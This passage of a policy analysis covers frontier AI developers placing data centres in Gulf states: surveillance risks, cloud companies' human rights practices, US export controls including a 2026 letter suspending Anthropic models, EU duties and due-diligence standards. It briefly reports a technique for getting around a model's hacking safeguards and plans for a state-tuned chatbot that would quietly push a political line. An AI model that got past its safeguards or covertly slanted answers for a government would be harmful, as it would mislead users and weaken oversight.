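When a government seeks data through its courts or police, the location of the data matters more than the size of the data centre. A company with staff and servers in a country will find it hard to refuse an order there, even if it has only one rack of servers. Yahoo's Chinese business gave the authorities account details for Shi Tao, a journalist who had sent a foreign website the government's instructions to the press. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2005. Yahoo, an American company, said it had been obliged to follow Chinese law.

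Saudi law gives the authorities broad powers over data and online content. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2023) describes a data protection law that lets government agencies obtain personal data and a cybercrime law that punishes material "impinging on public order, religious values, public morals, or privacy". Cloud providers must remove or block unlawful content when the authorities ask, and must report any they find themselves.

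Yet the Saudi government did not need a local data centre in the best-known cases. Its alleged agents looked up dissidents' accounts while working at Twitter in California. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2021) describes Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an anonymous critic on Twitter who was sentenced to 20 years in April 2021 after the authorities discovered his identity. Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student in Britain, was sentenced to 34 years in 2022 for her tweets. The tweets were public and someone had reported them through a government phone app, so the police needed neither stolen data nor AI. Saudi courts later cut her prison term to four years, and she was free by February 2025.

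A local cloud region could let the authorities obtain people's data without recruiting spies. It also affects people who never chose the cloud company, because banks, hospitals and phone operators store customer records there.

### The Saudi cloud regions

Google announced in December 2020 that it would open a cloud region in Saudi Arabia with the state oil company, Aramco. In May 2021, 39 organisations and individuals called on Google to halt the plan until it could show publicly how it would protect people's rights. According to Human Rights Watch, which signed the appeal, they wanted Google to consult people at risk, publish a summary of what it learned, say which government requests it would refuse, and set minimum standards for choosing future host countries. In reply to earlier letters, Google said it had commissioned an independent human rights assessment and acted on the results,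 but it did not say what it had changed.

A year later Google had still not published the assessment, according to the *Letter to Alphabet Shareholders* (2022), signed by the digital rights organisation Access Now and others. The letter supported a shareholder proposal for an assessment of cloud centres in countries with poor human rights records. The board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, opposed the proposal because it thought the company already disclosed enough, and the proposal failed. Alphabet's two founders hold special shares with just over half of the votes, so other shareholders cannot outvote them. Google's Saudi cloud region opened in November 2023.

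Microsoft announced its own Saudi cloud region in February 2023. Human Rights Watch wrote to the company that month and received answers, but Microsoft insisted that they stay off the record. In April, Microsoft (2023) replied publicly, promising "responsible cloud practices" and citing the Trusted Cloud Principles, a set of commitments by cloud companies about government access to data. It also cited its own policy, *Operating datacenters in countries or regions with human rights challenges*, which commits it to due diligence before it expands into a new country. Eighteen organisations later asked Microsoft to suspend the investment, publish its due diligence in full and list the kinds of government requests it would reject.

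These documents explain how Microsoft makes such decisions in general, but they are no substitute for the Saudi findings the organisations wanted. When shareholders proposed a report on data-centre locations, Microsoft's board called it "not necessary" because the company already published its commitments and review processes, according to Governance Intelligence's *Proposal Microsoft's overseas datacenter locations garners support*.

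On 31 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that its Saudi cloud region would open in November to government as well as private customers. Besides demanding other customers' data, a ministry could then run its own surveillance software on Microsoft's servers. Amazon also plans Saudi sites, and Access Now has called on it to stop. Access Now's *Bad For Human Rights And For Business* describes Amazon's answer to the group's detailed questions as "brief, inadequate, and dismissive".

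No public evidence shows that the Saudi authorities have used Google's Saudi cloud region to find or prosecute a critic. That is only mildly reassuring, because orders to hand over user data are usually secret. Google and Microsoft may have good safeguards, but they have not disclosed enough about them for a Saudi user to rely on them.

### A ChatGPT for the UAE

A government can also use AI to shape what people read. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide and would use OpenAI's tools in government, education and health care. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* later described plans, not yet settled in detail, for a separate Emirati model that would be fluent in the local dialect and might have content restrictions. One person who worked on the project said the UAE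 hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

The global version of ChatGPT is to remain available, with changes where Emirati law prohibits certain content. OpenAI plans to notify users in those cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*. A model that has learned to present the monarchy favourably could mislead people more effectively than an open refusal, because users would get no notice that something was missing.

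Neither version requires a cluster in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI is fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it a little further on selected examples. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training, and OpenAI could serve the result from Europe. A government with a few dozen chips could also fine-tune a downloaded open-weight model without OpenAI's agreement. Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence* reports that governments across the Middle East and Asia were already running DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on local machines, because their data rules kept them from using American services based abroad.

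Since August 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese developers train their models to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. This censorship depends on the government's power over the developers, which it would have even if they rented all their computing power from data centres in Malaysia.

### What Microsoft detected and stopped

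Cloud companies' terms of service forbid many of these uses, but a company can enforce them only if it notices a breach. The Unit 8200 case is the best evidence of whether companies can. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. The Guardian published its report about the stored phone calls on 6 August. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

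Microsoft acted within 50 days of the Guardian's report, but by then the unit had reportedly been using Azure for about three years. The company had promised customers not to look at their content, so its investigators had to rely on its own accounts, internal documents and messages. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that neither the company nor its law firm examined the stored data. Microsoft established that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report, but it could not determine exactly what the files contained.

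Local staff may have known more than headquarters. Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems, according to a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes cited by The Decoder. The subsidiary's head and several other managers have left. In the Gulf, local staff who told headquarters too much would have much more to fear from the government.

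Microsoft's withdrawal also had a limited effect on the customer. CBS News repeated the Guardian's report that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, though neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented. Microsoft kept supplying other services to the ministry. A single provider can make surveillance slower and more expensive by withdrawing, but a customer that can afford a rival service will soon find other storage.

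The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and has given employees an anonymous way to report misuse. These changes are sensible because a company that cannot read a customer's data has to learn about the customer's plans in some other way.

A developer that sells access to a chatbot can see more of what its users do. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, including one whose user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for tracking Uyghurs' travel. OpenAI could detect this because it could read the requests. Government customers often negotiate more privacy, and an agency that downloads an open-weight model has no outside provider that can monitor its use.

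Abuses would be harder to discover at a Gulf cluster than in Israel, where the Guardian had sources inside Israeli intelligence and could publish with an Israeli partner. An Emirati official who spoke to a reporter about a surveillance programme would risk years in prison, and the UAE has no independent press to pursue the story. Even if OpenAI discovered an abuse at Stargate UAE and withdrew its models, the chips would remain in the country.

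### American and Chinese suppliers compared

OpenAI presents Stargate UAE as a way to spread "democratic AI" before China can spread an autocratic kind. The argument is partly about geopolitical competition, but what matters for people in the UAE is its claim that an American supplier will restrain the government more than a Chinese one would.

Some evidence suggests that American cloud companies are more likely than Chinese ones to act against abuse by their customers. Microsoft withdrew services from a military customer after press reports and protests by its own employees, and no Chinese cloud company is known to have done anything similar. American companies also have to consider their own government. In February 2024 BIS put Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, on the Entity List because Egypt's government had used its products for mass surveillance and web censorship. Sandvine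 promised to leave dozens of non-democratic countries, and BIS took it off the list that October. The threat to its supplies changed Sandvine's business within months, after its contracts had failed to prevent the abuse.

However, Americans worked for Project Raven, an American company helped identify Shi Tao, and American chips ran the police system in Urumqi. A new American cluster also doesn't remove the Chinese equipment a government already has. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations told Computer Weekly that more American involvement would reduce the adoption of Chinese technology in the UAE, but that the Chinese AI already in its public surveillance and security systems would stay for some time. Emirati dissidents would probably face both American models and Chinese cameras. Jan Völkel, a political scientist who monitors the region, expects the UAE to use AI to surveil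 journalists and critics more efficiently.

Nothing in the public record shows that a compute contract has made a Gulf government treat its people better. Microsoft's investment in G42, for example, neither caused nor prevented a mass trial of government critics in Abu Dhabi. In July 2024, three months after Microsoft announced the investment, the court sentenced 43 people to life in prison. Mansoor, already in prison, received another 15 years.

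American officials had enough influence to get G42 to scrap its Chinese hardware. Adamson (2025), in *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy*, observes that the UAE was eager to address American concerns about China but did little about human rights and digital surveillance, which she doubts are high priorities for the Trump administration. The Emirati government might have refused a demand to release prisoners because, unlike replacing servers, releasing them would have affected its hold on power. The published agreements contain no such demand, so we don't know whether it would have refused.

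Langlois, in *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE*, argues for a more limited approach, in which the United States would refuse deals that violate basic human rights standards and cooperate on low-risk uses such as health care and urban planning. But a general-purpose cluster can switch from one use to another within hours, and even urban planning can involve records of where people go. Limits on who can use the cluster, such as barring the police or intelligence services, would be easier to check than limits on what it is used for.

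### Money, prestige and land

A hub also brings its host wealth and standing, and the government does need a large cluster to gain these. Based on the revenue estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a gigawatt of Blackwell chips would earn about $24 billion a year, equal to roughly 4 per cent of the Emirati economy. Much of that would pay for chips and go to foreign partners. Abu Dhabi, whose state funds manage well over a trillion dollars, could pay for its security services without this revenue.

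Prestige may matter more. A study of the UAE's political system that Computer Weekly cites found that the benefits of modernisation had given the ruling families a high degree of legitimacy. A successful AI industry could add to this, and many residents would welcome the jobs and services. It could also make foreign governments less willing to criticise a country that runs their companies' models. This effect on foreign criticism is plausible but hard to separate from the effects of oil, military bases and investment, which discouraged criticism of the Gulf monarchies long before anyone planned a cluster there.

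Construction can harm people too. DataVolt's campus at Oxagon is part of NEOM, a new city that Saudi Arabia is building. In May 2023, Human Rights Watch reported that three members of the Howeitat tribe faced execution on terrorism charges for resisting eviction to make way for NEOM. The evictions were for NEOM as a whole, and it is not clear whether anyone lived on the data centre's site.

Human Rights Watch also reported in December 2024 that migrant workers on Saudi Arabia's largest building projects, including NEOM, had paid illegal recruitment fees, gone without wages and worked in dangerous heat. Work on the Oxagon campus began almost two years later, so those findings do not cover it, and evidence about labour conditions on Gulf data-centre sites is missing. Labour conditions are far easier to check than how an intelligence service uses a server. A developer that plans to rent capacity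 in a Gulf data centre could ask for the contractors' payroll records and send someone to interview the workers in private.

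## What does the law require of developers about where they run their models?

No American or EU law in force in early December 2026 forbids developers from running their models in a country because its government is repressive. US embargoes close a few repressive countries to American developers, but Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE are not among them. Even China is only partly off limits. Morgan Lewis noted in February 2026 that the United States had no general embargo on selling technology to China or on giving Chinese customers access to data centres. Most binding rules that affect location concern who owns the equipment, who else uses it and how well the developer protects its model weights. Standards on how the people who live there are affected are mostly voluntary.

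### Sanctions

US sanctions, run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), come closest to banning developers from running models in particular places. OFAC's rules bind American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone inside the United States. They forbid nearly all trade and services with Cuba, Iran and North Korea, so an American developer can't rent servers in Iran and, with some exceptions, can't sell Iranians access to models run in the United States. Americans have also been barred from making new investments in Russia since April 2022, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that OFAC's Russia sanctions also cover certain cloud services.

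All four governments are repressive, but the United States imposed these measures largely over nuclear weapons, terrorism, war and, in Cuba's case, a Cold War dispute. Concern for people's rights can also be a reason to serve them. During the 2022 protests in Iran, OFAC widened an exception for communication tools, including cloud services that support them, to help Iranians get around censorship. The exception helps companies serve Iranians from abroad but gives them no reason to build a cluster in Iran.

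OFAC's human rights sanctions target people and organisations rather than countries. Under the Global Magnitsky programme, it can freeze the American assets of anyone it holds responsible for serious abuses. Americans may then not do business with that person or with any company at least half owned by listed people. In 2018 OFAC listed 17 Saudis over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. A similar listing could stop a developer from renting from one operator in Riyadh but not from another. Neither G42 nor Humain is on the list.

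Two newer rules add restrictions on China. Since January 2025 the Treasury has barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or that develop AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. The bar covers new ventures as well as share purchases, so an American developer probably could not set up a subsidiary in China to train a frontier model. A Justice Department rule of April 2025 restricts the access that companies from China, Russia and some other countries have to large quantities of Americans' sensitive personal data, including when they host it. The investment rule is unusual in prohibiting deals because of mass surveillance, but neither rule covers the Gulf.

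### Duties as a tenant and as an employer

A developer that ships its own chips abroad has the exporter's duties described earlier. One that only rents computing power usually exports no chips, but the EAR still apply to it. Under General Prohibition 10, nobody may buy, use, store, finance or service a controlled item if they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with it. Morgan Lewis point out that those verbs cover almost everything a data centre or its customers do with a chip. Awareness of a high probability of a violation again counts as knowledge. In July 2025 BIS reached its first settlement based on that wider standard, with a corporate penalty of $140 million.

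Suppose G42's approval lapses on 6 April 2027 and it then imports more chips without a licence. OpenAI would break the law if it ran models on those chips knowing how they had arrived, even though it had exported nothing. A tenant would have the same problem if it learned that its landlord was renting computing power to Chinese companies without the licence that section 744.24 requires. A promise in the lease is only a partial defence, since Morgan Lewis warn that standard clauses and self-certifications cannot outweigh other signs of a violation. They advise the parties to settle in the lease who decides on the equipment and who must supply the information for a licence.

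When BIS grants a licence, it can attach conditions on who may enter the site, who may log in and what the operator must report. These conditions bind the operator by law, and will often bind the developer by contract, as terms of its lease. The US government has not published the conditions for the Gulf, so a developer considering a lease there has to ask the operator for them. The UAE may have no such conditions, because approved companies can now import chips there without a licence.

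BIS also regulates what Americans do, even when they handle no American goods. Section 744.6 of the EAR requires them to get a licence before supporting work on weapons of mass destruction, or military intelligence work for listed countries, including China and Russia. BIS warned in May 2025 that training AI models for companies from embargoed states could count as such support. The rule applies to an American engineer in an Abu Dhabi data centre and to the engineer's employer. The Gulf monarchies are not on the military intelligence list.

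In July 2024 BIS proposed to require licences for American support to the intelligence services of most countries in Country Group D, which then included Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and to the police and security bodies of embargoed states. It had not finalised the proposal when the administration changed in January 2025. The proposed intelligence rule also exempted members of Country Group A:5, so it would have stopped covering the UAE when the country joined that group in July 2026.

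BIS can still put a particular security agency or its supplier on the Entity List, but according to S&P Global (2026), it added nobody between October 2025 and mid-July 2026, which CSIS calls the longest gap since 2008.

### Classification 4E091

The US government has also tried to control the models themselves, in two ways. First, the AI Diffusion Rule created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A developer would need about 29,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, to reach that total in 100 days.

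BIS reasoned that stolen weights are harder to contain than stolen chips, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere at once. It therefore required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, but exempted companies from the United States and its closest allies when they kept the weights in those countries. Elsewhere, developers could store the weights only under strict security conditions. BIS accepted that developers might need to keep some models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, and it put no new restrictions on using models through an app or API. A company could have served users in Riyadh from Frankfurt without a licence, but it would have needed permission to put the weights in Riyadh.

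This would have been the only US rule about where a developer keeps its weights. In explaining the rule, BIS cited an intelligence assessment that advanced models could assist human rights violations, for example through mass surveillance. But BIS sorted countries mainly by the risk of diversion, as it did for chips.

Developers never had to comply with 4E091, the control on model weights, and BIS removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Holland & Knight adds that BIS also removed a companion rule, which extended the control to some weights produced abroad. Private weights probably still fall under the EAR as software or technology, but in the residual class for items on no control list. Exporters can send such items to most countries without a licence. A developer may therefore copy its best model to a server in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh today, unless the recipient is on the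 Entity List or the developer knows of a prohibited use.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The second attempt came as an is-informed letter rather than a published rule. Anthropic received the letter on 12 June 2026, and it covered the company's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer the models or to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

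The government was apparently concerned about a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had seen revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Neither side has published enough for outsiders to judge who was right about the danger.

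On 26 June Commerce exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained blocked. In a third letter, dated 30 June, Commerce told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic then restored worldwide access to Fable 5. S&P Global calls the reversal partial, which fits the 26 June letter better than the 30 June one.

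Commerce cited two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence by letter when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The second ground is a poor fit, because the section applies to a short list of countries, while the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadians.

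Both grounds also depend on the claim that access to a model is an export. The EAR treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Giving a foreign employee the weights would probably count as a release. A customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights, code or design. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud, without receiving the technology behind it, was not an export.

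Harvard Law Review considers a possible reply based on distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a second model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. But under the EAR, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program does not count as an export, even though a skilled programmer can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the rules should treat laborious copying of models differently.

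Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a narrower theory, under which a particular answer from a model could itself be controlled technology if someone needed it to develop a controlled item. The theory could cover detailed help with a controlled weapon component, but the letter was about whole models and named no such items.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the letter. BIS withdrew the letter a week later, which gave the company most of what it was asking for. The courts may therefore not settle the question until BIS sends another letter.

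### Weights held abroad and models served abroad

Controls under 4E091 would have depended on where the model weights were, regardless of where the user was. The June letter's restriction on customers depended instead on the user's location. It cut off a user in Abu Dhabi whether the server was in Abu Dhabi or Virginia, so a developer could not have avoided the restriction by keeping its models in the United States.

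A developer with model weights in the Gulf would nonetheless have more to lose from such a letter. Its local engineers could no longer work on the model, its local customers could no longer use it, and it would still owe rent on the chips. The weights would remain in the data center, and although the letter from BIS would bind the developer, it would not recover any copy the host government had already taken.

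BIS could do this again quickly. Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments. Under a June executive order, developers can voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release, and Kessler said companies that ignore this process now know the bureau has tools to limit the spread of models. WilmerHale notes that the November rule on remote access also lets BIS impose licence requirements for chips by letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary classification for models above a stated technical threshold, which would let a company know the rule before it signed a ten-year lease.

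*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the shutdown cut off businesses and public bodies in allied countries without warning and without any remedy under their contracts. It recommends that such countries negotiate guarantees of access and seek control over inference on their own territory. The same reasoning gives a Gulf government a reason to want the weights nearby. Local hosting would protect it only partly, because an American developer has to obey an American order wherever its servers are. However, Washington could not switch off an open-weight model that the Gulf government had already downloaded.

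### Duties to secure the weights

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty applies if the provider sells the model in the EU, so on a natural reading it also covers copies of that model in Abu Dhabi.

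Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer sets a security goal and specifies which attackers it means to stop, including criminals, insiders and any others it expects. It also keeps a register of the devices and locations where it stores its model's weights, restricts physical access and encrypts the weights when not in use.

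The code mentions location, but it does not rule out any country or tell developers to treat a host government as an attacker. A company that stores model weights in Riyadh has to decide whether it expects the Saudi state to try to obtain them. If it does, its ordinary commercial controls will look inadequate. Otherwise, it should be able to explain to the Commission why it does not expect such an attempt.

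California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. The law sets no minimum standard of security and does not mention countries, but a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promised in its framework to keep frontier weights out of countries without independent courts, Californian officials could enforce that promise.

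New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach closely but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. Like California's law, it doesn't restrict where developers keep weights. Both states' penalties are small for a company that spends billions on a cluster, so the published framework probably matters mainly because journalists, investors and employees can hold the company to it.

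### Human rights due diligence

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the main international standard for what companies owe the people their business affects. Under them, every company should respect human rights wherever it operates, even where local law is weaker. They are not a treaty, and no court enforces them. They don't bar companies from any country, but a company operating where abuses are severe should look harder for harm and do more to prevent it.

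Under the Principles, a company carries out human rights due diligence continuously. It identifies who might be harmed, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action helped and reports publicly. It deals first with the most severe harms, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether they can be remedied. For a data centre in the Gulf, the imprisonment of a few dissidents would therefore rank above many smaller privacy breaches.

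What the company must do next depends on its part in the harm:

| Part in the harm | Meaning | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own action does the harm | Stop, and help to repair the harm |
| Contributing | The company helps or encourages someone else to do the harm | Stop its contribution, press the other party to stop, and help to repair the harm |
| Directly linked | A business partner does the harm, in connection with the company's products, services or operations | Press the partner to prevent or reduce the harm |

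The UN human rights office advised in 2017, in a case about banks, that a lender only linked to a harm could come to contribute to it if it knew of the problem and did too little about it for long enough. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that renews a government customer's contract after repeated warnings about that customer.

The Principles call the ability to change a partner's conduct "leverage". A company that has too little should try to gain more, for instance by acting with other customers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account how that would affect people's rights. The Principles allow a company to stay when the relationship is crucial to it, but the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company should see change. It also has to bear the legal and reputational consequences of staying.

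The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises adopt the same distinctions. About 50 governments support the Guidelines, including the United States but not China or any of the Gulf monarchies. A 2023 revision made clear that due diligence covers how customers use a company's technology. The Guidelines are voluntary for companies, but each participating government must run a contact point that hears complaints. Activists said Bahrain had used surveillance software from Gamma International against them. In 2015 the British contact point criticised the company for lacking human rights policies and due diligence, but it could not establish that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, and it had no power to impose a penalty.

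Binding law can still hold a company liable for taking part in a particular abuse. In 2021 French investigating judges charged Amesys with complicity in torture over its 2007 sale of an internet monitoring system to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. Such cases are slow and hard to prove, and they begin after people have already suffered.

### The EU due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 turns part of these standards into law, but EU legislators cut it back sharply in February 2026. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU. Member states have until July 2028 to write it into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are far above the threshold, and other frontier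 developers may well pass it by then.

The amended directive caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and leaves victims' claims for damages to national law. As a last resort, a company must suspend its dealings with an abusive partner, but it no longer has to end them.

For AI developers, the directive's definition of a supply chain matters more than its fines. The definition covers suppliers that help a company provide its service, so it should include a data-centre landlord in Saudi Arabia and the contractors who built the site. On the customers' side, it covers mainly the distribution and storage of physical goods. If a Saudi ministry bought access to a model and used it to search for critics, the directive would probably not require the developer to act, although the UN Principles would.

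### Leasing inference capacity from a state-owned operator

A hypothetical American developer plans to lease 20 megawatts, enough for about 6,900 Blackwell chips, from a Saudi state-owned operator for five years. It would use the chips to serve a private model to customers in the region. The operator owns the chips and runs the building, and its other customers include the Saudi interior ministry. The developer also sells its models in Europe and California.

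| What the developer has to do | Source | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Check that no sanctioned person owns half of the operator | OFAC sanctions | Binding |
| Stop using chips if it knows of an export violation | EAR, General Prohibition 10 | Binding |
| Follow the security and reporting terms of the operator's chip licence | BIS licence, through the lease | Binding on the operator, contractual for the developer |
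| Obtain a licence to send the weights | EAR | Not required at present, unless BIS sends a letter |
| Protect the weights adequately | EU AI Act | Binding |
| Keep a register of locations and name expected attackers | EU code of practice | Voluntary, accepted by signing |
| Publish a safety framework and keep to it | SB 53; RAISE Act from January 2027 | Binding |
| Find and reduce harm to residents | UN Principles, OECD Guidelines | Voluntary |
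| Do the same for harm in the supply chain | EU due diligence directive | Binding from July 2029, if large enough |
| Report government demands and allow inspections | Lease | Contractual, if the developer negotiates it |

Lawyers and security engineers would need a few months to work through most of the binding duties, and none of these duties would stop the deal. The ministry's presence in the building does not break any American rule unless the ministry is under sanctions or on the Entity List.

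Under the UN Principles, the developer should treat the ministry's presence as a warning, but it is not responsible for everything the ministry does. If the ministry analyses camera footage on its own racks with its own software, the harm is not directly linked to the developer's service, though critics could fairly say that the developer's rent helps pay for the building. If the operator secretly lets the ministry use the developer's model to read intercepted messages, the harm is directly linked, and the developer has to use its leverage. If the developer had been warned and had not read the model's activity logs, it would probably be contributing to the harm. If the developer itself handed over a critic's conversations and the critic was imprisoned as a result, it would share responsibility for the imprisonment, even if Saudi law required it to hand them over.

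Saudi law can thus force the developer to either violate a user's rights or expose its local staff to arrest. The developer can reduce this risk before it starts operating by storing no conversations in the country, keeping the encryption keys abroad and employing nobody in Riyadh who can retrieve user data. The police would then have much less to demand. Each precaution raises costs or slows the service a little, and some customers may want their data kept locally.

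A developer has the most leverage before it signs a lease, while the operator still wants a well-known American tenant. It can then ask for notice of government demands, outside inspectors, and interviews with construction workers. It can also ask for the right to leave without penalty if the operator helps a security service misuse the model. Without that right, a developer that discovered an abuse and left after one year could owe about $1.9 billion on a five-year lease that required payment for the full term. This assumes a lease of 20 megawatts of Blackwell chips, which bring in just under $40 million a month on the revenue estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

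Leaving responsibly takes preparation as well as money. Before announcing its departure, the developer would have to move its customers to another region, delete conversations and weights from the operator's machines, and revoke the keys. It would also have to consider any hospital that relied on the service, and users whom the authorities might suspect of giving it information.

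## Where have frontier developers chosen to build, and do their reasons hold?

Five of the seven leading American AI developers run data centres in the Gulf or plan to use one there. The exceptions are Anthropic and Meta, though Anthropic takes Emirati and Qatari money and sells its models through cloud companies that operate in the region. No law required these choices. The developers' public reasons combine claims that can be checked against figures with ethical judgements about what a company may do.

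### Sites, investors and published rules

The table covers the Gulf and China as of early December 2026, but not Singapore or Malaysia, where several of these companies also have sites. The third column includes only money that a company took directly, because any fund can buy shares in a listed company.

| Developer | Data centres in the Gulf and China | Gulf state money | Published rules on location or customers |
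|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stargate UAE, under construction | MGX | Does not serve China, Russia, Iran or North Korea; no known rule on host states |
| Anthropic | None of its own known | MGX, Qatar's sovereign fund and others; amounts undisclosed | Bars companies majority-owned from China and other countries it does not serve; wants frontier models developed in the US |
| Google | Cloud regions in Saudi Arabia and Qatar; project with Humain | Listed company | Does not offer Gemini in China; Saudi human rights assessment unpublished |
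| Microsoft | Cloud regions in the UAE and Qatar; Saudi region due in November 2026; Chinese regions run by a local partner | Listed company; MGX's partner in a data-centre fund | Due diligence policy for countries with human rights problems; Saudi findings unpublished |
| Amazon | Damaged regions in the UAE and Bahrain; Saudi region planned; Chinese regions run by local partners | Listed company | No known rule on host states |
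| Meta | None known | Listed company | No known rule on host states; anyone can download its open-weight models |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Saudi site of at least 500 megawatts, planned | MGX, Qatar's sovereign fund, Humain | No known rule on host states |

"None known" is weaker than a denial. Meta is on BIS's approved list for the UAE and could import chips there without a licence.

The announced sums are large but hard to compare. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* lists $10 billion for Google's partnership with Humain and $15.2 billion for Microsoft in the UAE, while Transformer gives $5.3 billion for Amazon's Saudi data centres. Microsoft's figure covers 2023 to 2029 and includes its stake in G42.

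### Training at home, serving users abroad

Anthropic is the only developer known to have publicly distinguished between developing models in the Gulf and selling them there. In July 2025 a spokesman said the supply chain for developing frontier models should be on American soil, but that the company would serve the Middle East commercially, according to *Anthropic* on the Greek news site Liberal.gr.

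Anthropic's known contracts mostly fit that position. In October 2026 it filed its S-1, the prospectus an American company needs before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports commitments of at least $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI by 2029. International Business Times' *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power* also reports 460 megawatts in West Virginia and a $10 billion deal for computing power from a data centre in Norway. Anthropic's plans for the Norwegian site are not public. Training frontier models there would break the spokesman's rule, but serving users from there would not.

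When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, it said the cluster could serve people within 2,000 miles, or up to half of the world's population. A signal takes about 32 milliseconds to travel that distance and back. This delay affects users waiting for a model's response but not training, so the claim is about inference. OpenAI did not promise in the announcement to keep training out of Abu Dhabi. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI are not known to have made such a promise either.

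A developer's own limits on where it builds may also not apply to its partners. In November 2025 Brad Smith of Microsoft wrote that the company's chips in the UAE gave customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. If Microsoft runs Anthropic's models in the UAE rather than forwarding requests to another region, copies of their weights are already there.

### OpenAI's "democratic AI"

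When OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025, it defined democratic AI to include people's freedom to choose how they use and direct AI, free competition, and preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced the UAE as the programme's first partner.

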